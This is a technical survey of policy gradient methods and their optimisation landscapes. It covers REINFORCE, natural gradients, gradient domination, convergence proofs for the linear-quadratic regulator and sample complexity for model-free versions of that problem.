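# Optimisation landscapes of policy gradient methods for learned control policies

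## Policy gradients and optimisation landscapes: the basic ideas

Policy gradient methods train a controller by trial and error. The controller, or policy, is a rule with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A training program runs the policy, scores the outcome, estimates how a small change in each parameter would alter the score, and moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that should improve it. It repeats this process, often many thousands of times. Control engineers used this approach long before the present wave of machine learning, mostly on systems whose equations they did not know well (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies*). In 2026 developers apply it to robots that walk or handle objects, and to language-model agents, which carry out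 tasks by writing text, running code and calling other software.

The optimisation landscape is the score as a function of the policy's parameters. If a cost is convex, shaped like a single bowl, then going downhill in small enough steps leads to the bottom. The cost of a policy is usually not convex, even when both the system and the policy are linear. Largely for this reason, control theorists from the 1980s on preferred to recast their problems as convex programs where they could, and proofs about policy gradients came late. The subject's two questions are when following the gradient reaches the best policy and whether that policy is safe.

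### The return as a function of the parameters

At each time step t the system is in a state sₜ, the policy picks an action aₜ, the agent receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ), and the system moves to a new state, possibly at random. Write π_θ(a | s) for the probability that a policy with parameters θ chooses action a in state s. The return is the expected sum of rewards. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use the common version in which later rewards count for less:

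J(θ) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

Control engineers usually minimise a cost rather than maximise a return. Maximising a return is the same as minimising its negative, so the same terms apply to both. A linear controller applies the action u = −Kx in state x, and the entries of the matrix K are its parameters. In the linear-quadratic regulator, the cost J(K) adds up squared deviations of the state and squared control effort. A gradient step replaces K by K − α∇J(K), where α is the step size.

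Let f be a cost to be minimised. A stationary point is a parameter setting where the gradient ∇f is zero, so a gradient step changes nothing. It may be the global minimum, a spurious local optimum or a saddle. A spurious local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, although a better one exists in the same class. At a saddle, some small changes improve the policy and others worsen it. The function x² − y² has a saddle at the origin, uphill along x and downhill along y. Gradient descent stops at this saddle only from special starting points, since any slight displacement in y grows with every step, but getting past a saddle can take a long time. On a plateau, the gradient is tiny but nonzero, and the policy is still far from optimal. When the training budget is finite, a wide plateau can be as bad as a spurious local optimum. A nonconvex landscape is benign, as the term is used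 here, if it has no spurious local optima, though it may still have saddles or plateaus.

A function is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. The number L limits how sharply the surface can curve, and therefore how long a step can be before the local slope becomes a bad guide:

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (L/2)‖y − x‖².

A sublevel set contains every parameter setting whose cost is at most a given level. Descent that lowers the cost at each step never leaves the sublevel set in which it began, so it is often enough to prove that the landscape is well behaved on that set. Here, a set is connected if a path inside it joins any two of its points. Connectedness matters in control because J(K) is finite only for stabilising policies, those under which the state does not grow without bound, and for some kinds of controller these policies form separate pieces.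 Descent with small steps cannot move from one piece to another.

### Estimating the gradient from behaviour

The equations of the system are usually unknown, so the gradient has to come from observed runs. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to get it. In modern notation, let τ stand for a whole run of states and actions, R(τ) for its total reward and p_θ(τ) for its probability. Then J(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) R(τ), with the sum over all runs. Since ∇p = p ∇log p,

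∇J(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) ].

The probability of a run is a product: the probability of the start state, times the policy's probability for each action, times the system's probability for each transition. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain θ. Hence

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ].

The gradient formula no longer contains the unknown system's dynamics, so a program can estimate the gradient by running the policy, recording the actions, and multiplying the total reward by a quantity computed from the policy alone. Williams called algorithms of this form REINFORCE. The estimate from one run is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average, but it is often far from the true gradient.

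Subtracting a constant baseline b from the reward does not change the average gradient estimate, because E[∇log p_θ(τ)] = Σ ∇p_θ(τ) = ∇1 = 0, but it can greatly change the variance. Suppose there are two actions, both with fixed positive rewards. Without a baseline, every action the program tries becomes more likely, including the worse one, and Williams observed that training can settle on the worse action. If b lies between the two rewards, every update favours the better action. The average also stays the same if b depends on the current state. Chi and colleagues give the usual choice of b, which is the expected return from that state. Subtracting it leaves the advantage of the chosen action over the policy's average behaviour.

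A cruder estimate needs no action probabilities at all. Draw a direction u at random, with independent standard normal entries, run the policy with parameters θ + δu and again with θ − δu, and compare:

g = u · [J(θ + δu) − J(θ − δu)] / (2δ).

For small δ the fraction is close to the slope of J along u, and the average of g over many directions is close to ∇J. This is called a zeroth-order estimate because it uses values of J and no derivatives. It works for deterministic policies and for simulators that can't be differentiated, but it is noisy. With d parameters, the squared length of g averages about d + 2 times that of the true gradient, even if every measurement of J is exact, and errors in measuring J enter g divided by δ. This method is closely related to REINFORCE. Williams studied a unit that draws a number y from a normal distribution and uses REINFORCE to adjust the mean. The mean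 moves towards y when y has scored better than recent draws, and away from it otherwise. If y is itself a controller parameter, this procedure is a perturb-and-compare search.

Either way the direction of the step depends on how the designer wrote the parameters down. Expressing one of them in millimetres instead of metres changes which direction counts as steepest. Kakade (2002), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, proposed to measure the length of a step by how much it changes the distribution of actions. The tool is the Fisher information matrix,

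F(θ) = E[ ∇log π_θ(a | s) ∇log π_θ(a | s)ᵀ ],

averaged over the states that the policy visits, and the natural policy gradient is F(θ)⁻¹∇J(θ).

Kakade's smallest example shows how much this can matter. In each of two states, i and j, the agent can stay or cross over. Staying at i earns 1 per step, staying at j earns 2, and crossing earns nothing. The policy starts out staying at i with probability 0.8 and at j with probability 0.1. The ordinary gradient weights each state's parameter by how often the policy visits that state, so the tendency to stay at i strengthens faster, visits to j become rarer, and progress at j slows further. The average reward stays at about 1 while the share of time spent in j drops from 0.2 to as little as 10⁻⁷. The natural gradient cuts the time to the optimum by a factor of 10⁷, although the ordinary gradient improves faster at the start.

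### Landscape, estimate and step rule

Kakade computed the gradients in that example exactly, so sampling error did not cause the delay. The plateau is a property of the landscape and would slow any method that follows the ordinary gradient, however accurately the gradient is known. Training can also fail because the gradient estimate is too noisy or the step rule is wrong. Even on f(x) = x², which is easy to minimise, gradient descent with a step size above 1 moves x further from zero at every step.

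The three causes call for different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, using a problem with a single state, a finite list of actions and a fixed positive reward for each. They used a softmax policy, which gives every action a score and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. With exact gradients, the plain policy gradient method closes the gap to the best reward at a rate of 1/t after t steps, and the natural gradient closes it exponentially fast. With gradients estimated from sampled actions, the plain method still converges to the best action, but the natural gradient has a positive probability of settling on a wrong one. A third method, which divides the gradient by its length, is also exponentially fast with exact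 gradients and fails in the same way with sampled ones.

When the program draws an action, the sampled natural gradient raises that action's score by the step size times its reward divided by its probability, and leaves the other scores unchanged. A poor action drawn early therefore becomes more likely to be drawn again, and each further draw raises its score by at least the step size times its reward. For two actions with rewards 1 and 0.5, equal starting probabilities and a step size of 1, multiplying the probabilities of successive draws gives a chance of about 24 per cent that the program never tries the better action. Williams described similar behaviour in 1992 and compared it to a random walk between two absorbing barriers, which drifts in the right direction but can still end at the wrong barrier.

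In such a failed run, the policy ends up almost always taking the inferior action, with a gradient close to zero. The landscape has no spurious local optima, although the run appears to be stuck in one. With exact gradients, the same step rule reaches the best action from the same start.

The plain method escapes because its increments shrink as an action's probability approaches 1, which leaves time for the alternatives to be tried. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that it converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant step size, even with noisy rewards, provided that no two actions have the same average reward. Fine-tuning language models is one of the uses that motivate the work. Mei and colleagues proved that an algorithm with no outside information about which actions are good must have some positive probability of failing if it is to converge faster than order 1/t.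 Their proof assumes noiseless rewards, but noise seems unlikely to make the problem easier.

### Why gradient domination is enough

Many of the positive results about policy gradients rest on one inequality or a weakened form of it. Let f* be the lowest value of the cost. The function f satisfies gradient domination if, for some constant c and every x,

f(x) − f* ≤ c‖∇f(x)‖².

The remaining gap is then at most c times the squared length of the gradient. If the gradient is zero, so is the gap, which rules out spurious optima and saddles. The bound also limits plateaus, since the gradient at a policy far from optimal can be very small only if c is large.

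Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, give a proof of convergence that takes three lines. They credit the result to Boris Polyak, who published it in 1963. Suppose that f is L-smooth and take steps of size 1/L, so that the next point is x − ∇f(x)/L. Putting this point into the smoothness inequality gives

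f(next) ≤ f(x) − ‖∇f(x)‖² / (2L).

By gradient domination ‖∇f(x)‖² is at least (f(x) − f*)/c. Substitute that and subtract f* from both sides:

f(next) − f* ≤ (1 − 1/(2Lc)) (f(x) − f*).

Every step shrinks the gap by at least the same factor, so the gap falls exponentially. The proof never uses convexity.

Karimi and colleagues give the example f(x) = x² + 3 sin²(x). Its second derivative, 2 + 6 cos(2x), ranges from −4 to 8, so the function is not convex and L = 8. The slope falls to about 1.5 near x = 2.2 but reaches zero only at the minimum, x = 0. Gradient domination holds with c = 16, which makes the guaranteed factor per step 1 − 1/256. Starting from x = 3, nine steps of size 1/8 bring x to within 0.00001 of the minimum, whereas the bound guarantees only that the gap between f and its minimum value shrinks by about 3.5 per cent. Constants in proofs of this kind are often a poor guide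 to the speed seen in practice.

Noise changes the conclusion in a specific way. Suppose that each step uses an unbiased estimate of the gradient whose squared length averages at most G², and that the step size α is constant and smaller than c. The bound of Karimi and colleagues then becomes, after k steps,

expected gap ≤ (1 − α/c)ᵏ × (initial gap) + LcG²α/2.

The second term does not shrink as k grows, so training stalls at an error floor proportional to the step size, even though the landscape has no traps. Reducing the step size as training proceeds lowers this floor.

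Some problems satisfy only a weaker form, in which the gap is at most c times the gradient's length rather than its square. The same argument then shows that the gap is at most 2Lc²/k after k steps, a much slower decrease than exponential. In other problems c depends on the current policy and can become very large, which is why softmax policies have plateaus without spurious optima.

Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026), in *Smooth, globally Polyak-Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares*, prove that every infinitely differentiable function on Euclidean space that satisfies the strong form globally can be written as f* + ‖φ(x)‖², where φ is a smooth map whose derivative has full rank everywhere. In suitable coordinates, the landscape is therefore a sum of squares. The set of minimisers is also connected, so a problem whose optimal policies form two separate sets cannot satisfy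 the condition globally. Sontag (2026), in *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares*, points out that the global condition fails for the continuous-time linear-quadratic regulator, and proves the same sum-of-squares structure under a weaker condition that this regulator does satisfy. The weaker condition keeps the usual relation between slope and gap near the optimum, but further away it requires only that the slope stay above some positive function of the gap. Karimi and colleagues note that typical neural networks have stationary points that are not optimal, so these networks cannot satisfy gradient domination everywhere.

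Even where it holds, gradient domination concerns only the distance to the lowest value of the specified cost, in the situations that occurred in training. If the cost omits something that matters, descent leads efficiently to the best policy for the wrong cost. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (Cen and Chi, 2023) bounds the effect of a change in the start states. When their frequencies in use differ from those in training, the gap to the best return can grow by a factor of up to the largest ratio of a start state's frequency in use to its frequency in training. For example, a start state that makes up 0.1 per cent of training runs and 10 per cent of real ones allows a hundredfold increase. If a start state that occurs in use never occurred in training, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

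## The linear-quadratic regulator with exact gradients

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is one of the few control problems whose nonconvex landscape theorists understand completely. Since Rudolf Kalman's work in the 1960s, engineers have solved it through the Riccati equation, a matrix equation that gives the best controller when the system's equations are known. Sontag (2025), in *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization*, traces the idea of minimising the cost directly over the controller's entries to Levine and Athans in 1970. Almost five decades later, Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that gradient descent with exact gradients reaches the best controller from any initial controller that stabilises the system.

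### The cost and its gradient

The state x is a vector that evolves as xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ. The matrix A describes what the state does if left alone, and B describes how the action u enters. Under the policy uₜ = −Kxₜ the state follows xₜ₊₁ = (A − BK)xₜ. The start state x₀ is random, with Σ₀ = E[x₀x₀ᵀ], and the cost, written C(K) from here on, is

C(K) = E[ Σₜ (xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ) ].

The matrices Q and R are positive definite, so every nonzero state and every nonzero action has a positive cost. If the start states cover all directions, C(K) is finite exactly when every eigenvalue of A − BK has magnitude below 1, which makes the state converge to zero.

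Two matrices summarise how a controller behaves. The first, P_K, gives the total future cost from a state x as xᵀP_Kx. This cost is what the agent pays now plus what it will pay from the next state onwards, hence

P_K = Q + KᵀRK + (A − BK)ᵀP_K(A − BK).

The second, Σ_K = E[Σₜ xₜxₜᵀ], adds up how far the state strays in each direction over a whole run.

To find the gradient, suppose that the agent uses K + D for a single step in state x and then returns to K. To first order, the total cost changes by 2xᵀDᵀE_Kx, where

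E_K = (R + BᵀP_KB)K − BᵀP_KA.

Using K + D at every step adds up these effects over all the states of the run, so Σ_K takes the place of xxᵀ and

∇C(K) = 2E_KΣ_K.

E_K is zero when changing the gain for one step cannot lower the cost. Σ_K weights each direction by how much the state moves along it.

### One state and one gain

The smallest example has a single state and a single gain: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ, with Q = R = 1 and a start state whose mean square is 1. The action u = −kx multiplies the state by 1 − k at each step, and summing the geometric series gives

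C(k) = (1 + k²)/(2k − k²), for 0 < k < 2.

When k is near 0, the controller hardly reacts and deviations linger. When k is near 2, it overcorrects and the state oscillates with almost no decay. The slope of the cost is 2(k² + k − 1)/(2k − k²)², which between 0 and 2 is zero only at k ≈ 0.618, where the cost is about 1.618.

At k = 0.1 the cost is 5.32 and the slope is about −49.3. A gradient step of size 0.01 moves k to 0.593 and lowers the cost to 1.620. A step of size 0.1 moves k to 5.03, where each time step multiplies the state by −4.03 and the true cost is infinite. The formula for C(k) is invalid there because the series it sums diverges, but it still gives about −1.73, which is below the optimal cost. A program that evaluates the formula without checking stability would accept this step as a large improvement.

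The slope at k = 0.1 is so steep because the controller is close to instability. The optimum is only 0.518 away.

### Where convexity fails

The cost in this example is convex. It equals −1 + 1/(2k) + 5/(2(2 − k)), and both fractions curve upwards between 0 and 2. With two states convexity can fail. Take A = 0 and B = I, the identity matrix, so that the closed-loop matrix A − BK is simply −K, and choose two controllers whose closed-loop matrices are

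[[0, 4], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [4, 0]].

The square of each matrix is zero, so either controller brings every state to zero within two steps. The controller halfway between them has the closed-loop matrix [[0, 2], [2, 0]], with eigenvalues 2 and −2, so the state grows without bound from most starting points. If Q, R and Σ₀ are also identity matrices, each of the two controllers has a cost of 34, while their average has infinite cost. The cost is therefore not convex, since a convex function could not exceed 34 anywhere on the line between them. Fazel and colleagues use a similar example with three states.

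A bent path does join the two controllers. It scales the first one down to K = 0, then scales up from there to the second. Every controller on this path is stable. On the first leg the cost at scale s is 2 + 32s², so it falls all the way to K = 0, the optimum here. Such a path always exists in LQR. Zhang and Jia (2024), in *Convergence of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Control Problem in Infinite Horizon*, prove this for a continuous-time version with random disturbances. In their problem the stabilising controllers are exactly the matrices K = YP⁻¹ for which the pair (Y, P) satisfies a linear matrix inequality. Those pairs form a convex set, which is connected, and YP⁻¹ is a continuous function of (Y, P), so the set of stabilising controllers is connected too.

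A connected set could still contain spurious local optima. Gradient domination excludes them.

### Why every stationary point is optimal

The proof by Fazel and colleagues compares K with the best controller K* one action at a time. Write V_K(x) = xᵀP_Kx for the cost of following K from x. In a cost problem, the advantage of an action u is the extra cost of taking u once and then following K:

Adv_K(x, u) = xᵀQx + uᵀRu + V_K(Ax + Bu) − V_K(x).

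A negative advantage therefore means that the deviation saves cost.

**Step 1: turn the cost difference into a sum of advantages.** Let K′ be any other stabilising controller, and let x′ₜ and u′ₜ be the states and actions that it produces from x. By the definition above, its cost at time t equals Adv_K(x′ₜ, u′ₜ) + V_K(x′ₜ) − V_K(x′ₜ₊₁). In the sum over time the V terms cancel in pairs, apart from the initial V_K(x), and the leftover at the far end tends to zero because K′ is stabilising. Hence

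V_K′(x) − V_K(x) = Σₜ Adv_K(x′ₜ, u′ₜ).

This is exact, however far apart the two controllers are. It is the step that connects local information at K with the global optimum.

**Step 2: complete the square.** Let D = K′ − K and G = R + BᵀP_KB. For the action u = −K′x,

Adv_K = 2xᵀDᵀE_Kx + xᵀDᵀGDx
= xᵀ(D + G⁻¹E_K)ᵀG(D + G⁻¹E_K)x − xᵀE_KᵀG⁻¹E_Kx.

The squared term cannot be negative. One deviation in state x can therefore save at most xᵀE_KᵀG⁻¹E_Kx.

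**Step 3: add up the savings along the best controller's run.** Set K′ = K*, sum over time and average over start states. With Σ* short for Σ_K at K = K*,

C(K) − C(K*) ≤ tr(Σ*E_KᵀG⁻¹E_K) ≤ (‖Σ*‖/σ_min(R)) ‖E_K‖².

Here tr is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), ‖Σ*‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ*, σ_min(R) is the smallest eigenvalue of R, and ‖E_K‖² is the sum of the squared entries of E_K. The second inequality holds because G is at least as large as R.

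**Step 4: replace E_K by the gradient.** Since ∇C(K) = 2E_KΣ_K, we have E_K = ½∇C(K)Σ_K⁻¹. The start state is part of every run, so the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_K is at least μ, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ₀. Therefore

C(K) − C(K*) ≤ c‖∇C(K)‖², with c = ‖Σ*‖/(4μ²σ_min(R)).

This is gradient domination, so the LQR landscape has no spurious local optima and no saddles. The constant c comes from Hu and colleagues, and the one Fazel and colleagues give is four times as large. In the one-state example, c is 0.293, while the ratio of the optimality gap to the squared gradient norm peaks at about 0.10.

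Step 4 requires every entry of K to be free. But if one part of a network has no access to another part's measurements, some entries must be zero. The gradient then contains only the entries of 2E_KΣ_K that correspond to free entries of K, and these can all be zero even when E_K is not. For such sparse controllers, *LQR through the Lens of First Order Methods* (Bu, Mesbahi and colleagues, 2019) guarantees only slower-than-exponential convergence to a stationary point, which may not be the best controller.

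### Keeping the iterates stable

Exponential convergence also requires smoothness, and C(K) is not smooth over all stabilising controllers. Averaging the identities of Steps 1 and 2 over start states gives

C(K′) − C(K) = 2tr(Σ_K′DᵀE_K) + tr(Σ_K′DᵀGD).

If the right-hand side contained Σ_K instead of Σ_K′, it would be the linear term given by the gradient plus an ordinary quadratic, and smoothness would follow immediately. The two matrices are close for a small step, but Σ_K′ grows without limit as K′ approaches the stability boundary, because disturbances take longer and longer to die out. In the one-state example, the curvature is about 6 at the optimum, 1,000 at k = 0.1 and a million at k = 0.01, so no single constant L bounds it over the whole interval.

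The same blow-up keeps gradient descent away from the boundary. Hu and colleagues describe the cost as a barrier because C(K) tends to infinity both at the boundary and as the entries of K grow. Each sublevel set is therefore bounded and lies at a positive distance from the unstable controllers, so the curvature has a finite maximum L on the set. The first gradient step moves in a straight line from K₀, with a step size of at most 1/L. While the line stays inside the sublevel set of C(K₀), the smoothness inequality keeps the cost below C(K₀). The cost would have to return to C(K₀) before the line could leave the set, so the whole step stays inside. The new controller is stable and has a lower cost, so the same argument applies to the next step.

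Fazel and colleagues also give an explicit safe distance. Every K′ closer to K than

σ_min(Q)μ / (4C(K)‖B‖(‖A − BK‖ + 1))

stabilises the system, where ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. A controller on the verge of instability must have a very large Σ_K′, whereas a move this short can change Σ_K only by a limited amount. At k = 0.1 the formula allows a move of about 0.025, a quarter of the true distance to the boundary.

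The barrier exists because the cost is summed over an infinite horizon. If the sum stops after a fixed number of steps, the cost is finite for every K, and a gradient step can lower it while moving from a stabilising K to a destabilising one.

### Three update rules

On the sublevel set, both conditions of the basic convergence theorem hold, so gradient descent shrinks the gap to the best cost exponentially. Fazel and colleagues analyse two other updates as well:

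- gradient descent: K − α∇C(K)
- natural gradient: K − α∇C(K)Σ_K⁻¹ = K − 2αE_K
- Gauss-Newton: K − αG⁻¹∇C(K)Σ_K⁻¹ = K − 2αG⁻¹E_K

The natural gradient removes the weighting by Σ_K that caused the blow-up near the boundary. If a linear policy adds Gaussian noise of fixed variance to its actions, the Fisher matrix is block diagonal, with the same multiple of Σ_K in every block. This is therefore the same rescaling that Kakade proposed. At k = 0.1, the rescaling divides the slope of −49.3 by 5.26, so a step of size 0.1 leads to k = 1.04, which is stable, instead of 5.03.

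Gauss-Newton with α = ½ sets D = −G⁻¹E_K, which makes the squared term in Step 2 zero. The new gain, G⁻¹BᵀP_KA, gives the best action in every state if K is used for all later steps. Reinforcement learning researchers call this policy iteration. Kleinman published it for continuous time in 1968, and Hewer for discrete time in 1971. Fazel and colleagues state their result for α = 1, but the factor of 2 in the gradient makes ½ the correct value, which Hu and colleagues give. A step with α = 1 would not reduce the cost. From k = 0.1, it leads to k = 1.583, where the cost is again 5.32.

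The table gives the guarantees in terms of g = ‖R‖ + ‖B‖²C(K₀)/μ, an upper bound on the size of G during the run. For the one-state example started at k = 0.1, the last two columns show the guaranteed maximum number of steps to cut the gap to 1 per cent of its initial value and the number the method actually takes.

| Update | What it requires | Factor on the gap per step, at most | Steps guaranteed | Steps taken |
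|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, α = 1/L | ∇C(K) | 1 − 2μ²σ_min(R)/(L‖Σ*‖) | about 2,700 | about 140 |
| Natural gradient, α = 1/(2g) | ∇C(K) and Σ_K | 1 − μσ_min(R)/(g‖Σ*‖) | 32 | 3 |
| Gauss-Newton, α = ½ | ∇C(K), Σ_K and G | 1 − μ/‖Σ*‖ | 3 | 2 |

Gradient descent is slow here because one step size has to suit the whole sublevel set. The curvature of 1,000 at the start limits the step size to 0.001. Near the optimum, where the curvature is 6, a step of that size removes only 0.6 per cent of the remaining distance. Recomputing L as the cost falls would allow longer steps later.

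Gauss-Newton gives k = 0.842, then 0.637, then 0.6182. Bu and colleagues prove that near the optimum, the error after each step is at most proportional to the square of the previous error. Fazel and colleagues had shown only a reduction by a constant factor per step. Bu and colleagues also prove that the controllers converge, not only their costs.

The faster methods require more information. Anyone who can observe the states can estimate Σ_K, but G contains B and P_K, and an engineer who knows the system that well could solve the Riccati equation instead. The advantages of gradient descent are that it extends to learning from samples when A and B are unknown, and that every controller along the way is stable and usable. Fazel and colleagues contrast the second advantage with the semidefinite program for LQR, a convex reformulation whose variable is P. If the solver stops early, its current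 P may not correspond to any stabilising controller.

### What the constants hide

All three rates are exponential, but all three constants can make convergence very slow, for example when the starting policy is close to instability. Zhang and Jia derive an explicit L for their continuous-time problem. It grows with the cube of the starting cost if the random disturbances do not depend on the action, and with up to the fifth power if they do. The one-state example follows the cubic pattern as k approaches 0. Starting at k = 0.01 instead of 0.1 raises the cost from 5 to 50 and cuts the permitted step by a factor of a thousand. Descent still converges, but it needs more steps than most training budgets allow.

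Start states that barely excite some direction have a similar effect, because they make μ small. Suppose there are two independent copies of the one-state system, each with an initial gain of 0.1, and the second copy's start state has a mean square of 0.001 instead of 1. The slope of the cost with respect to the second gain is then −0.049 instead of −49.3. In the 140 steps that bring the first gain close to its optimum, the second moves from 0.100 to 0.106. This slow progress is hard to see in the total cost, since the second system contributes only about 0.005 to it. The natural gradient divides by Σ_K, so the factor 0.001 cancels and both gains improve at the same speed. The published bound for the natural gradient still contains 1/μ and is too pessimistic in this case.

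The theorem fails without excitation. Bu and colleagues point out that the cost from one fixed start state can be finite for an unstable controller, because the run may never enter the unstable direction. They avoid this by summing the costs from a full set of linearly independent start states. Random disturbances that push the state in every direction at each step also work, and their covariance then replaces Σ₀.

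Gradient domination also depends on the length of the time step. For the continuous-time system dx/dt = u, Sontag computes the cost (1 + k²)/(2k). Every positive gain is stable, so for large k the cost grows only in proportion to k and its slope approaches ½. The gap to the optimal cost therefore grows without bound as k increases while the gradient stays bounded, so global gradient domination fails in continuous time. From a large gain, the cost falls at a nearly constant rate, and exponential convergence begins only closer to the optimum. A digital controller that acts at intervals of length h has the cost (1 + k²)/(k(2 − kh)), which for h = 1 is the cost in the one-state example. Gradient domination holds for each h > 0, but the smallest valid c rises from about 0.10 at h = 1 to about 41 at h = 0.01. Sontag shows that the guarantee becomes useless as h goes to zero, so a global constant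 from discrete-time theory means little for a controller that updates very often.

The assumptions on Q, R and the start states are also stronger than the classical theory requires. An optimal linear controller exists whenever some controller stabilises the system and every unstable motion affects the cost. *Revisiting Strong Duality, Hidden Convexity, and Gradient Dominance* (2025) gives an example in which these weaker conditions hold but gradient domination fails.

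Gradient domination and smoothness away from the boundary also hold for several variants of LQR. Diaz, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Entropy Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control*, use both properties for a system with a one-dimensional state, noise that scales with the state and the action, and a stochastic policy. Their objective rewards randomness in the actions, and gradient updates of both the gain and the spread of the actions still reach the global optimum.

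Finding one controller for several systems at once is harder. Engineers attempt this when they train on many simulated variants of a machine, hoping that the real one resembles them. An average of gradient-dominated costs need not be gradient dominated. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) proves that the average is gradient dominated if the systems differ by less than a fixed threshold. The proof first shows that the gap is at most a multiple of the squared gradient plus an error term. If the systems are similar enough, the error is at most a quarter of the gap, so the inequality reduces to ordinary gradient domination with a slightly worse constant. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) proves convergence to stationary points, but it proves exponential convergence to the best shared controller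 only by assuming gradient domination. Neither paper proves that such a method finds the best shared controller when the systems differ widely.

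## The linear-quadratic regulator learned from samples, without a model

An engineer who does not know A and B cannot compute ∇C(K), but can still run a controller and measure its cost. Model-free methods estimate the gradient from such runs, called rollouts. The landscape does not change, so gradient domination still rules out suboptimal local minima. However, the estimates are noisy, and one bad step can move K out of the stabilising set, where the cost is infinite and there is no gradient to guide it back.

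### Gradients from rollouts

Write C(K; x₀) for the cost of one run from the start state x₀, and d for the number of entries of K. Let U be a random direction, drawn uniformly from the matrices of K's shape whose squared entries sum to 1. Malik, Pananjady and colleagues (2018), in *Derivative-Free Methods for Policy Optimization*, analyse two estimates. The one-point estimate uses a single rollout:

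g₁ = (d/r) C(K + rU; x₀) U.

The two-point estimate is a version of the earlier zeroth-order estimate that runs two controllers from the same start state:

g₂ = (d/2r) [C(K + rU; x₀) − C(K − rU; x₀)] U.

When the smoothing radius r is small, both estimates average to roughly the gradient. But g₁ also includes the term (d/r)C(K; x₀)U, which comes from the cost of K itself and cancels in g₂. Although this term averages to zero, it can be much larger than the slope term in any single rollout.

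In the earlier one-state example, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ with a start state of 1 or −1, the true slope is zero at the best gain. The one-point estimate there is about ±16.5 with r = 0.1 and about ±162 with r = 0.01, with the sign depending on the direction drawn. The two-point estimate is −0.03 with r = 0.1 and −0.0003 with r = 0.01. At k = 0.1, with r = 0.01 and a step size of 0.001, which is safe for exact gradients there, the first one-point update moves k to either 0.69 or −0.39 with equal probability, and the second gain is unstable.

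Both estimates are also slightly biased, because their expected value is the gradient of a smoothed cost, which replaces C(K) with its mean over a ball of radius r around K. If C is L-smooth near K, this bias is at most Lr. A smaller r reduces the bias, but the variance of the one-point estimate grows as 1/r².

The other bias comes from stopping a rollout after h steps. Li and Xie (2026), in *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, bound the missing cost by

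(1 − σ_min(Q)/C(K))ʰ C(K)‖x₀‖²,

for start states whose covariance is the identity matrix. A state x costs at least σ_min(Q)‖x‖² now and at most C(K)‖x‖² in total, so every step uses up at least the fraction σ_min(Q)/C(K) of what remains. The required length therefore grows only logarithmically with the accuracy, but it is roughly proportional to the cost of the controller. In the one-state example, 3 steps capture 99 per cent of the cost at the best gain, 22 steps at k = 0.1 and about 230 at k = 0.01. *On the Robustness of Derivative-free Methods for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) also derives the rollout length that reliable cost estimates need, and studies how perturbations affect the method.

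Short rollouts can hide instability. Over 22 steps, the gain 0.01 accumulates a cost of about 18 and the unstable gain −0.01 a cost of about 27, although their true costs are 50 and infinity, respectively.

### The algorithm

The two-point method needs a stabilising controller K, a step size α, a radius r and a rollout length h. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a direction U and a start state x₀.
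2. Run K + rU from x₀ for h steps and add up the cost.
3. Reset the system to x₀, run K − rU for h steps and add up the cost.
4. Compute g₂ and replace K by K − αg₂.

The one-point method skips step 3 and uses g₁. Fazel and colleagues average many one-point estimates before each update to keep it close to an exact gradient step. They also use the same rollouts to estimate Σ_K for the natural gradient.

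Song, Gros and Iannelli (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression*, compute policy updates without perturbing the controller, using recorded transitions that each consist of a state, an action and the next state. For any fixed K, the equation for the future cost P_K turns each transition into a linear equation in the unknown entries of P_K, BᵀP_KA and BᵀP_KB. Solving these equations gives everything the natural gradient and Gauss-Newton updates require. The recorded actions need not come from K, so the same dataset can be used for every update. Disturbances in the recorded next states bias ordinary least squares, so Song and colleagues solve a min-max problem instead, which removes the bias.

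### How many samples

The table compares published guarantees for reaching a cost within ε of the optimum. All of them start from a stabilising controller. The totals leave out logarithmic factors, except where the rate is purely logarithmic. *Convergence and sample complexity of gradient methods for the model-free linear quadratic regulator problem* (Mohammadi, Zare and colleagues, 2019) is set in continuous time.

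| Result | System and noise | Data per update | Total for accuracy ε | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fazel and colleagues | random start state, no disturbances | many rollouts | polynomial in 1/ε | above 1 − e⁻ⁿ for n state variables |
| Malik and colleagues, one-point | random start state, or disturbances with a discounted cost | 1 rollout | 1/ε² rollouts | 3/4 |
| Malik and colleagues, two-point | random start state, no disturbances | 2 rollouts | 1/ε rollouts | 3/4 |
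| Mohammadi and colleagues | continuous time | two-point estimates | log(1/ε) cost evaluations | – |
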